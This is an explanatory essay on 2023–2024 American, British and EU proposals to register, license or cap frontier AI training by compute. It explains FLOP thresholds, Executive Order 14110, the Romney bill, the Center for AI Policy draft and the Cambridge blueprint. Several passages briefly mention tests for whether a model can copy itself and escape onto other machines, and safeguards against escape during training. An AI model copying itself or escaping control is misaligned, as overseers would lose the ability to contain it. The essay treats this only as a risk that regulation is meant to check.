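# Domestic AI licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024 as models for international compute caps

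## Registration, licenses and caps explained

In 2023 and 2024, legislators, companies and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe proposed that anyone building the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models should first register with a government or get a license from one. Many of these proposals based this requirement on the amount of computing used to train a model. In the same period, others drafted treaties that would forbid training above a fixed amount of computing anywhere in the world, or have an international body certify each country's rules.

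The national and international plans use many of the same terms, which can obscure differences between them. For example, a license requirement and a worldwide ban can start at the same number of operations, but a developer that crosses this threshold may continue with a license under the requirement and must stop under the ban. It is hard to judge how far the treaty plans build on the national ones without knowing what the threshold measures and what happens when a developer crosses it.

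### Measuring a training run

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers as it processes data, which takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. One step of that arithmetic, such as a single addition or multiplication, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines the term as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model.

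FLOP/s means operations per second. It measures the speed of a chip or a data center, and the total number of operations, measured in FLOP, also depends on how long the hardware runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single NVIDIA A100, a data-center chip that runs at 312 trillion operations per second. In a week it executes 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

People who work on AI policy fairly often confuse total operations with operations per second. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from a Washington think tank, states the training thresholds in American bills as operations per second, although they are totals. One law can use both units, which adds to the confusion. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and on any cluster of machines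 in one data center with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second (Federal Register, 2023). President Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

To get from speed to size, take a developer with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. That is roughly the figure that NVIDIA advertises for its H100 chip in one common number format. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so only a fraction of the advertised speed does useful work. If this fraction, the utilization, is 40 percent, the cluster delivers:

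10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s

At about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day, the developer reaches 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290.

Real runs fall in the same range. Meta's Llama Team reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that its largest model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, on up to 16,000 H100 chips at a utilization of 38 to 43 percent. At the 40 percent assumed in the example above, that is about 69 days of uninterrupted work. Utilization can be lower, however. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s for a newer NVIDIA chip but a steady utilization of only 21 percent in pre-training, the long first stage of training. Each chip had more than twice the peak speed of a chip in the example but did less than 20 percent more useful work per second.

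Few developers would wait 290 days. The research institute Epoch AI sees economic reasons to keep runs under about nine months, so a developer aiming for 10^26 FLOP would rather add chips. Epoch AI estimates that the data center Amazon and the AI company Anthropic run at New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. If the whole site worked on a single run at 40 percent utilization, it would pass 10^25 FLOP in ten hours and 10^26 in about four days. The site is no longer the largest data center, and by November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gave that rank to SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

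A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time, so the frontier moves. Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it ranked in the top five by training compute when it came out. In mid-2024 Heim and Koessler placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and no developer had yet officially reported a model at the upper figure. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Leading developers can now cross the 10^26 threshold, which was above every existing model when the White House chose it.

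### One training run under four kinds of rule

Let the developer with the 10,000 chips plan a run of slightly more than 10^26 FLOP, and let every rule begin at exactly 10^26.

Under registration, the developer tells a regulator who it is and what it intends to train. It needs no approval and can start training as planned. The EU's AI Act includes a duty of this sort, at a lower threshold and alongside other duties. Under *Recital 112*, developers must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold. Registration gives the government early knowledge of new models. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that until recently governments learned of new cutting-edge models only when a company announced them or volunteered the information.

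Compute reporting extends the duty to large training runs and the machines used for them. The developer may have to disclose how many chips it holds, their location and their combined speed. If it rents them, a know-your-customer rule may require the cloud company to check its identity and report the run as well. Under the two thresholds in Biden's order, this developer would have had to report its run but not its cluster, because 10,000 such chips have a theoretical maximum of 10^19 FLOP/s, a tenth of the cluster threshold. Again, the requirement does not delay the start of the run. The Commerce Department's proposed rule to implement the order, published in the Federal Register (2024), called for quarterly notices of runs planned within six months and answers to follow-up questions within 30 days, but gave the department no power to refuse a run.

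Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it trains a model, and training without permission is illegal. The developer applies and submits evidence, which the regulator uses to make its decision. Belfield sketches how a reporting duty could grow into a license in stages. First the company gives notice of a planned run. Later it must also submit a risk assessment, perhaps a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that operators of nuclear power plants already write. Finally, the regulator approves or refuses the run beforehand, as regulators do with rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. Approval may come with conditions on security or testing, and the regulator may require a second approval before release. Many schemes also sort models into tiers, so that a run of 10^25 FLOP might require registration and one of 10^26 FLOP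 a license.

Under a cap, the developer cannot apply for permission. The run is illegal for every developer the rule covers, however good their safeguards. The developer can train a smaller model or try to get the cap raised. The regulator has to judge only whether a developer has exceeded the cap, not whether its plan is safe.

The largest step is therefore the last one, to a cap. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer then has further duties, but it may continue training and may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. A cap at 10^25 FLOP would prohibit training above the same threshold, and the developer could not avoid it by making that argument.

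Several of the researchers who did most to explain compute thresholds want them used only to trigger scrutiny. Heim and Koessler call such a threshold an "initial filter" that picks out models for testing, and the test results then determine which safeguards each model needs. They argue that a crude measure should trigger inexpensive, reversible duties, and that stricter duties call for a higher threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats compute, capability and risk thresholds as having separate functions, none of which can replace another. If a threshold catches a harmless model, a filter makes the developer spend some time and money on tests, while a cap keeps everyone from having the model. An argument for a cap therefore needs a further reason, such as doubt that any test could show a larger model to be safe.

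Counting rules also matter more under a cap. The AI Act's *Recital 111* includes compute used for synthetic data and for fine-tuning, which adjusts a model after its main training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent in 2024. They think the exact method is not critical while training compute grows about fourfold a year. That seems right for a threshold used as a filter, but if a developer plans a run just below a cap, the counting method would determine whether the run is allowed.

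### Why legislators chose computing power

Lawmakers who worry about dangerous capabilities would rather regulate those directly, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after release, as Belfield notes. By then somebody may have stolen or misused the model. A rule that applies before training therefore has to be based on a quantity that is known in advance.

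Training compute is such a quantity. A common approximation, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* also uses, counts six operations for each active parameter and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Meta's largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the figure Meta published, and anyone with the two inputs could have calculated it before training began. Developers have to do such calculations anyway because they must set aside the chips in advance. For this reason, the AI Act expects them to know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold.

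A compute threshold is useful only if training compute is related to danger. Researchers have observed that a model's prediction errors shrink as its training compute grows, a pattern they call scaling laws. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risks. Heim and Koessler stress that none of these correlations is perfect and that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. This weakness matters more for a treaty limit than for a filter.

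The second attraction of a compute threshold was the cost of reaching it. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in chip rental and one of 10^26 about $70 million, at an optimistic $1.80 per chip-hour. The developer in the example would need about 69 million chip-hours to reach 10^26, which would cost about $125 million at that price. At either cost, a university laboratory or a small startup stays well below the threshold and files nothing. In September 2024 the Commerce Department estimated in the Federal Register that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its reporting thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". Belfield thought international rules could concentrate on five to ten companies. The group at the top remains small. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) follows the computing of five leading developers.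 But prices fall, and Heim and Koessler warn that a fixed threshold will eventually apply to smaller companies.

A third reason is the hardware, and it carries over most directly to international plans. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute with the other main ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and hard to keep from anyone. A large training run needs thousands of specialized chips in a data center that draws a great deal of power, so outsiders have some chance of detecting it. Governments can also count chips and withhold them. A few companies dominate chip design, chip fabrication and the production of chipmaking machines. Belfield finds this supply chain more concentrated than the one for nuclear goods. Many of its steps have one to three suppliers, while each item on the control lists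 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear exports, has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Cloud companies can also confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model or its data, which matters between states that would never open their laboratories to each other.

### Main proposals, March 2023 to the end of 2024

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models
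- May 2023: testimony to the US Senate by Sam Altman, head of OpenAI; Microsoft's *Governing AI*
- June 2023: the call for licensing by Labour, then Britain's main opposition party
- July 2023: *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues
- August 2023: *International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Robert Trager and colleagues
- September 2023: the framework of US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley
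- October 2023: Executive Order 14110
- November 2023: Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's treaty proposal for a global compute cap
- April 2024: the model bill of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group
- May 2024: the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments
- August 2024: entry into force of the EU's AI Act
- September 2024: the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule; Belfield's plan for four institutions; the veto of California's S.B. 1047
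- October 2024: *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues

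## Licensing and reporting proposals in the United States

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should regulate the AI industry through a licensing agency. Over the next year and a half, companies, researchers, senators and an advocacy group drafted half a dozen schemes. These differed widely on what would need a license: training a model, releasing it, storing it or running the data center. Congress passed none of them. The only duty that took effect was a reporting requirement that President Biden imposed by executive order, and it lasted less than fifteen months.

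### What OpenAI, Microsoft and a group of researchers proposed

In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Altman suggests licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. When Senator John Kennedy asks for two or three concrete reforms, Altman names a new agency that could grant and revoke licenses, safety tests that a model must pass before deployment, and audits by independent experts. One test would check whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other machines.

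Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models the law would cover. Altman answered that the easiest threshold to set was an amount of computing, which would have to go up or down as developers found more efficient algorithms. He would have preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents, though he thought it harder to set. He did not want to hold back small companies, open-source developers or academic researchers. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he had in mind models approaching artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work. He did not want to require a license for what models could do in 2023.

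The senators and witnesses compared AI to other regulated industries, and the comparisons support different laws. Senator Lindsey Graham chose nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which implies that a developer should need permission before training a model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, preferred the Food and Drug Administration, which requires companies to show that a product's benefits outweigh its harms. A drug company needs approval before it sells a drug, so this comparison supports a license for release rather than for training. IBM's Christina Montgomery saw no need for a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, although she conceded under Graham's questioning that some tools might need a license.

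Graham also warned that the rules would never quite work without some action on China. Altman agreed that some controls should have global effect but did not think they had to come from a world organization. According to the law firm Pillsbury, others called for an international regulator modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programs. The Senate discussed a national license the same day.

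Altman's emphasis had changed by May 2025, when he next testified before Congress and stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI down (Fortune, 2025).

A week after the first hearing, Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, endorsed the call for licensing and supplied much of the detail. *Governing AI* proposed one license for developing or deploying a highly capable model and another for operating the data centers that run such models. Developers would give advance notice of large training runs, look for dangerous or unexpected capabilities, have inside and outside experts test the model before release, and pass several checkpoints. Data center operators would have to meet cybersecurity and physical security standards, and might also have to show that they comply with export controls.

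Microsoft's proposed data center license was meant to make its model license enforceable. A developer that trains without permission will not report itself, but its cloud provider can see that the chips are in use. Microsoft therefore proposed a know-your-customer rule, modeled on the one in banking, under which data center operators would report any computing use that looks like a large training run. Developers could deploy their models only in licensed data centers. Microsoft had a commercial interest in this arrangement, since it had built the Iowa data center where OpenAI developed GPT-4, but it added that developers could build and license their own facilities.

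Microsoft, much like Altman, considered training compute a workable but imperfect starting point for the licensing threshold and thought governments should soon move to one based on capabilities. It also wanted the licensing system to provide a basis for cooperation between countries with shared safety goals, because anyone with access to a model's weights (the parameters that training has produced) can easily copy them to another country, where an American license has no force.

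*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) was more cautious about licenses. Its 24 authors included people at universities and research institutes and at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that governments needed a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and a way to make developers comply. Licensing was one option for ensuring compliance, and a supervisory authority that could identify and punish violations was another. They thought of any licensing as mainly for deployment and only "potentially" for development.

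"Frontier AI Regulation," published in July 2023, gives three reasons for regulating frontier models that also support early intervention: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model after release, and a model can spread quickly beyond anyone's control. The paper therefore proposes covering models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, without waiting for proof that they do. As a first test it suggests some very large amount of training compute, to be refined later because better data and algorithms can produce the same performance with less. It acknowledges that its definition is not precise enough for a law. Robert Trager, one of its 24 authors, was also lead author of the paper on international certification published the following month.

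### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

The first licensing plan from members of Congress came on September 8, 2023. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the subcommittee that had heard Altman. Their framework was an outline for a future law, and CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists its five pillars:

- a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body
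- legal accountability for harms
- national security and international competition
- transparency
- protection for consumers and children

The senators used the words "license" and "register" almost interchangeably. The pillar's title refers to a licensing regime, but under it "[c]ompanies developing sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models should be required to register", as quoted by the law-firm blog Inside Privacy (2023). The senators evidently wanted more than ordinary registration, because the oversight body could audit companies seeking licenses. Under the conditions described in WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023), a company would have to test its models for potential harm before deployment, disclose incidents after launch and allow an independent third party to audit the models. Registration is therefore best understood as the first step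 in applying for a license.

The framework contains no compute figure. WIRED gives OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a license, and Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is a fifth of the threshold in Biden's executive order, issued seven weeks later, so licensing models of GPT-4's class would have covered developers that the order did not. The number of these developers would also have grown each year as better algorithms reduced the compute needed to match GPT-4.

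A compute threshold would not have suited the whole plan, because the senators also wanted licenses for "high risk" applications such as face recognition, which may not need a large training run. The licensing body would therefore have had a very broad mandate. Anna Lenhart, a researcher who had led an AI ethics initiative at IBM, welcomed the framework but told WIRED she could not see how one body would have the expertise to oversee AI in cars, health care and housing.

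Only the framework's pillar on national security and international competition deals with foreign policy. Congress would use export controls, sanctions and other restrictions to limit the transfer of advanced models and related technology to adversaries and to countries engaged in human rights violations. A treaty cap would need the agreement of those adversaries, and the framework includes no plan for seeking it.

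Four days after the launch, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the subcommittee that the senators' proposed licensing regime struck a "sensible balance". In his written testimony, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (Smith, 2023), he again proposed that developers of highly capable models use only licensed cloud infrastructure and that cloud companies know who is using such models in sensitive cases. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year, but he and Hawley introduced no bill for the licensing system in 2023 or 2024.

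### Compute reporting under Executive Order 14110

President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 without waiting for Congress to legislate. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information from industries important to national defense. It imposed reporting requirements but did not create a license.

Alongside the model threshold of 10^26 operations, the order set a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, because a much smaller model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. A company that had trained a model above either threshold, or planned to, had to report its training activities, how it protected them from theft, who held the model's weights and how the model had performed in red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm. The Commerce Department could replace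 these provisional thresholds.

The owner of a cluster above the threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s, with fast network connections between its machines, had to report its location and total computing power. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, that threshold works out to 100,000 chips. If such a cluster ran at 40 percent utilization, it would reach the model threshold quickly:

10^26 / (10^20 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

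Anyone who had to report a cluster could therefore train a reportable model on it within a month. Someone with a smaller cluster could train such a model over a longer period, and the government would then learn of the training only from the model report.

The Commerce Department proposed two sets of rules in 2024. The first, a know-your-customer rule published in January, would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could assist cyberattacks. The second, published in September, would have required quarterly notices and narrowed the definition of a cluster by raising the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

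The Commerce Department had not finalized its quarterly reporting rule when Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The government had already used the Defense Production Act to demand information from leading developers, but the order's mandate for those demands ended that day. An act of Congress would have been harder to undo because a president cannot repeal one alone.

### From a license to a veto: the Romney proposals

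In April 2024 four senators (Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King) published a framework that kept the order's threshold of 10^26 operations and added a licensing requirement. It was much narrower than the Blumenthal-Hawley plan, covering only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. It applied only to models above the threshold that were general-purpose or intended for one of those fields. The senators did not decide who would run the system, but listed an interagency body, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency as options.

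In December the four senators and Democrat Maggie Hassan introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill kept the threshold and proposed a review office in the Commerce Department, but dropped the license.

| Stage | Framework, April 2024 | Bill, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Sellers and cloud companies report large purchases or uses of computing and vet their customers | Owners report data centers of 10^20 FLOP/s; chip sellers and cloud companies identify foreign customers |
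| Training | Developer notifies the government before a run and builds in safeguards | Developer follows red-teaming and cybersecurity standards and reports on them |
| Release | Developer needs a license, in tiers according to risk | Developer evaluates the model and gives written notice; the government may prohibit release |

Neither version required a license for training. Under the framework, the licensing tiers determined how widely a developer could share a finished model. For example, a developer might let anyone download a low-risk model but offer a riskier one only to vetted customers.

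AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the bill, contains the full procedure. The developer first runs an evaluation designed by the review office. It measures how much the model increases someone's ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat, compared with someone without such a model. The developer then submits the results with written notice of its plan to deploy. The office may open a review, which it must finish within 90 days of accepting the notice. It can prohibit deployment if it finds that the developer has not done enough to reduce the risks. The developer may request another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

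Unlike a licensing requirement, the bill would have let a developer deploy a model once it had filed its evaluation and notice, unless the government prohibited the deployment. The Secretary could have set timelines by regulation, possibly including a waiting period, but the bill itself did not contain one. Knowingly deploying a prohibited model would have carried a penalty of up to ten years in prison, and other violations would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

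The bill also defines a covered model as one "accessible to users in the United States", so a foreign developer that offered its model to Americans would have faced the same review as OpenAI. But a developer that used a model only internally would not have faced review, however dangerous the model was. This is a considerable gap if the concern is theft or what a model might do before release.

Like Blumenthal and Hawley, the sponsors saw foreign countries mainly as rivals. The bill's opening section calls for the American industry to maintain an advantage over foreign adversaries, and its know-your-customer standards apply only to dealings with foreigners. Congress ended its session two weeks after they introduced the bill, and AGORA lists it as defunct.

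### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

The most detailed American licensing plan came from the Center for AI Policy, which published a complete draft law for members of Congress to use as they wished. Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) introduced the draft on April 9, 2024, as the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, and argued that private companies lack the incentives to address AI's risks fully. Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that the draft covers one part of a larger plan by the consultancy Gladstone AI.

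The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in thezvi's *RTFB*, went through the bill section by section. It would create a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, under a head whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a leading AI company in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. The agency could pay many of its staff 150 percent of the normal government rate. It would sort models into four tiers:

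| Tier | Models covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Less than 10^24 FLOP in the final training run | None |
| Medium concern | At least 10^24 FLOP, without the features of a higher tier | Registration before training; monthly tests |
| High concern | A capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Permits |
| Extremely high concern | For the agency to define within 12 months | Special deployment rules, due within 30 months |

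Only the threshold between low and medium concern depends directly on training compute. It is set at 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's order. With the chips, utilization and $1.80 hourly price used earlier, a developer could reach it for about $1.25 million. Mowshowitz, who supported much of the bill, thought this threshold was too low. But the duties in the medium tier are light, and models enter the high tier because of their capabilities. The bill therefore uses compute as the kind of first filter that Heim and Koessler recommend.

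Suppose a startup rents 2,000 of those chips for a training run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the largest runs of 2024. At 40 percent utilization the chips deliver 8 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so the run takes about 87 days and costs about $7.5 million. The run passes 10^24 FLOP after two weeks.

To register, the startup files a plan before training begins that identifies the developer, the maximum amount of compute, the purpose of the model and the place of training, including any cloud service. The plan needs no approval, but it must also give the model's final scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability. Mowshowitz found this odd, since the model does not yet exist.

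The startup tests the model every month during training. At the second test, on day 60, the model scores above 80 percent on one of the benchmarks named in the bill. The startup must report the result and stop training, because the model now counts as high concern. By then the startup has used about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP and spent about $5.2 million. A developer planning a model near the frontier from the outset would need permits before starting.

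A *hardware permit* covers a particular set of machines, and any substantial addition needs a new application. The agency scores the applicant on cybersecurity, protection against physical theft and checks on customers. For rented chips, the cloud company would presumably do most of this work.

To get a training permit, the startup now has to specify the most capable model it intends to produce, explain why that would be safe and offer a theory of how the model's capabilities will develop. It must say what it will do if the theory proves wrong, up to a complete halt. It also needs a maximum compute budget, a schedule and measures to prevent the model from escaping during training.

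The agency randomly selects three human officials, whom the bill calls "AI judges", to decide each application. With help from private technical experts, the judges have 60 days to approve the application, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for revisions. Conditions can include outside audits, limits on compute or mandatory insurance. The startup had only 27 days of training left, so the review could take more than twice as long as the remaining training. If the startup keeps paying for the idle chips, a 60-day wait will cost it another $5.2 million.

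Meeting the criteria would not guarantee approval. Agency officials would write scoring rubrics, publish them as rules and update them at least yearly. They could score an applicant's resources, abilities and reputation as well as its plans. This discretion would let the agency refuse a careless company whose paperwork was in order, but it would also make the outcome hard for a startup to predict.

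Once training ends, the startup needs a weights permit to possess the finished weights. The agency considers how dangerous the weights are, how well the startup protects them and whether access is limited to people with the right permits. Publishing the weights openly would fail several of the rubrics, though the bill also requires the judges to weigh the benefits of open-source development and bars automatic decisions.

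The last permit, the deployment permit, covers the final version of the model and a specific set of users. The startup must give evidence that the model behaves as intended under plausible conditions, and show how it will trace misuse, monitor the model and shut it down if necessary. The agency also considers whether the model could help cause a catastrophe directly, advance AI capabilities itself or spread on its own.

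One deployment rubric scores the startup's plan for preventing use of the model, access to it and reverse engineering in places without adequate AI safety legislation. To score that plan, American officials would have to judge other countries' laws, much as an international body would under a system of jurisdictional certification. A foreign government could then improve its citizens' access to American models by passing stricter laws. The resemblance is limited, because the rubric is only one factor in a score, a single country makes the judgment, and the bill includes no agreed standard or means of inspecting enforcement abroad. Mowshowitz disliked the rubric and argued that a developer with adequate precautions should be able to serve users anywhere.

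If the panel refuses any of the permits, the startup can appeal to a standing board and then to the courts. If it trains despite a refusal, those responsible face 10 to 25 years in prison. But anyone who improves a frontier model without ever applying commits only a misdemeanor, punishable by six months to a year in jail. Mowshowitz pointed out that this creates a strange incentive not to apply.

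A developer with a specialized product could avoid most of the procedure through a fast track, which requires a form of less than two pages. The bill lists self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection and search engines among the uses that should qualify. A separate clause exempts existing systems.

The tier of extremely high concern is one of two other parts of the bill that come closer to a cap than anything else in the American proposals. Its rules would take into account whether developers can prove mathematically that a model is safe, and whether the model is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction or to copy itself. Mowshowitz thought that no truly dangerous model could meet such a standard with current methods, which would make the tier a ban for now. However, the ban would depend on capability rather than training compute, and a developer with the necessary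 proof could still get approval.

The section on emergency powers would let the president declare an AI emergency for up to a year, with any extension needing the approval of Congress. During that time the government could suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware and impose a general moratorium. A moratorium on training would stop every developer in the country regardless of their safeguards, just as a cap stops all training above its threshold. But it would be temporary and would apply only in the United States.

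### The 2025 revision

Critics attacked the 2024 bill as soon as it appeared, partly on constitutional grounds. On April 29, 2025, the Center for AI Policy (2025) published a new version, the Responsible AI Act. It kept the deployment permits, the dedicated federal office, the security standards and know-your-customer rules for data centers, and the emergency powers. It also added provisions to the emergency powers on compensating innocent parties.

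The biggest change was that the new bill exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on training and those that create narrow AI with limited applications. At the price used above, $1 billion buys about 8 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 800 times the threshold between low and medium concern in the 2024 bill, and more than Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest training run on its list. The comparison is approximate because a developer's spending may cover several runs and costs other than chips. Even so, the startup with the $7.5 million model would not have to file anything.

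Unlike a threshold in operations, a threshold in dollars also allows larger training runs as computing becomes cheaper. The revised bill's $1 billion threshold would therefore have continued to cover only the biggest spenders, while exempting ever larger runs.

The new version also changed who examines the models. In the 2024 version, the agency's judges were to score each application themselves, with help from private evaluators. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) would instead require the developer to have an independent private auditor confirm that its safeguards are adequate to prevent a catastrophe. The federal office, now named the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audit and could demand further safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. This reduces the government's technical work, but it makes the system depend on auditors who are competent and independent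 of the companies they examine.

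## Licensing debates in Britain and the European Union

In early June 2023, three weeks after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Britain's Labour Party, then in opposition, proposed something similar. Its digital policy spokesperson, Lucy Powell, told the *Guardian* that developers should not work on advanced AI without a license, as Fox News reported in *Experts warn artificial intelligence could lead to 'extinction'*. She was most worried about the "lack of any regulation of the large language models", the text-trained systems that companies build into many other products. She wanted rules on how developers build, manage and control these models, so her license would have applied to the models themselves and not only to uses such as hiring or medicine.

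Powell suggested that an arm's-length body, a public agency that ministers do not run from day to day, could issue the licenses, as happens with medicines and nuclear power. The Spectator's *Labour's AI attack strategy comes unstuck* (2023) was critical, arguing that an opposition needs to offer more than a promise to do better. As in the Senate, the comparisons with medicines and nuclear power leave open whether a developer would need permission to train a model or only to release it. Powell spoke of a license to work on advanced AI, which is closer to the nuclear model, but she named no compute threshold above which a developer would need one.

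### The Cambridge blueprint

Shahar Avin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, worked out in much more detail how a national licensing system might operate. The Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint, which Avin published as *AI Regulation*, is a flowchart that follows a model from the decision to train it to its public release. Avin expected the system to affect fewer than 1 percent of developers.

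The company that supplies the computing power makes the first check. It must know its customers and turn away anyone on a sanctions list. The next step depends on the risks posed by the model's expected capabilities. A low-risk model leaves the scheme and is subject only to ordinary law. The developer of a high-risk model needs either a license from the national regulator or approval through a recognized peer review process. Training a very-high-risk model is a serious crime.

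A developer with permission must still work up to a full-sized run in stages. It first assesses the risks, has an auditor review the assessment and reports to the regulator. Then it trains the smallest version that can usefully be tested and gives it to outside evaluators. If they find nothing unexpected, the developer trains progressively larger versions and submits checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model, for further evaluation. If dangerous behavior appears that nobody predicted, the developer must stop development, tell the regulator and warn others in the field, much as security researchers issue alerts about software flaws.

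Borrowing an idea from drug patents, Avin proposes giving the developer exclusive rights to a model for some years after release. Auditors would then examine it again. If the model is safe enough by then, it would become open source, but if it is still dangerous, a national body or an international consortium would take it over.

The blueprint originated in Britain and would be enforced nationally, but several parts depend on international cooperation. An international group of experts would standardize how developers measure and report training compute and data. A similar process would set and revise the practices required for high-risk development, such as strong cybersecurity. Each national regulator would still choose its own risk thresholds and issue its own licenses. For example, a regulator in London could require a license starting at 10^25 FLOP and one in Tokyo at 10^26, but both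 would count operations the same way.

A worldwide cap would need the same agreement on counting, but the blueprint goes no further toward one. Its ban on very-high-risk training resembles a cap because no license can lift it, but the ban depends on expected capabilities, and each country would define it for itself. Avin also lists threats that the scheme does not address, including national security uses of AI and conflict between countries that fear "falling behind", both of which a treaty would have to deal with.

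Avin marked the regulator, the license and the criminal ban as "not started". Britain still had none of them in late 2026.

### Britain's bill, from promise to postponement

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government preferred voluntary commitments over licenses. In November 2023 it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and campaigners for a worldwide compute cap addressed proposals to the summit. The government also founded the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. The institute had no legal right to access models and relied on an agreement made at the summit that developers would give it access before release.

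Sunak's ministers did not rule out a law, but they set conditions for one, which the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes in *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. Ministers would have to conclude that existing measures were inadequate and that existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. They would also need to have found a targeted remedy, and to doubt that all the relevant companies would keep their voluntary commitments. The firm likened this to a policy of putting things off until tomorrow. In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name any developers that had refused access to their models and to publish their reasons for refusing. The committee evidently did not take compliance for granted, and doubt about compliance was one of the ministers' conditions for a law.

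Labour won the election in July 2024. In the King's Speech, which set out its legislative program, the new government promised to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models" (quoted in Bond, *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*), but it no longer used the word "license". By September, press reports suggested a bill that would make companies' existing safety commitments legally binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024).

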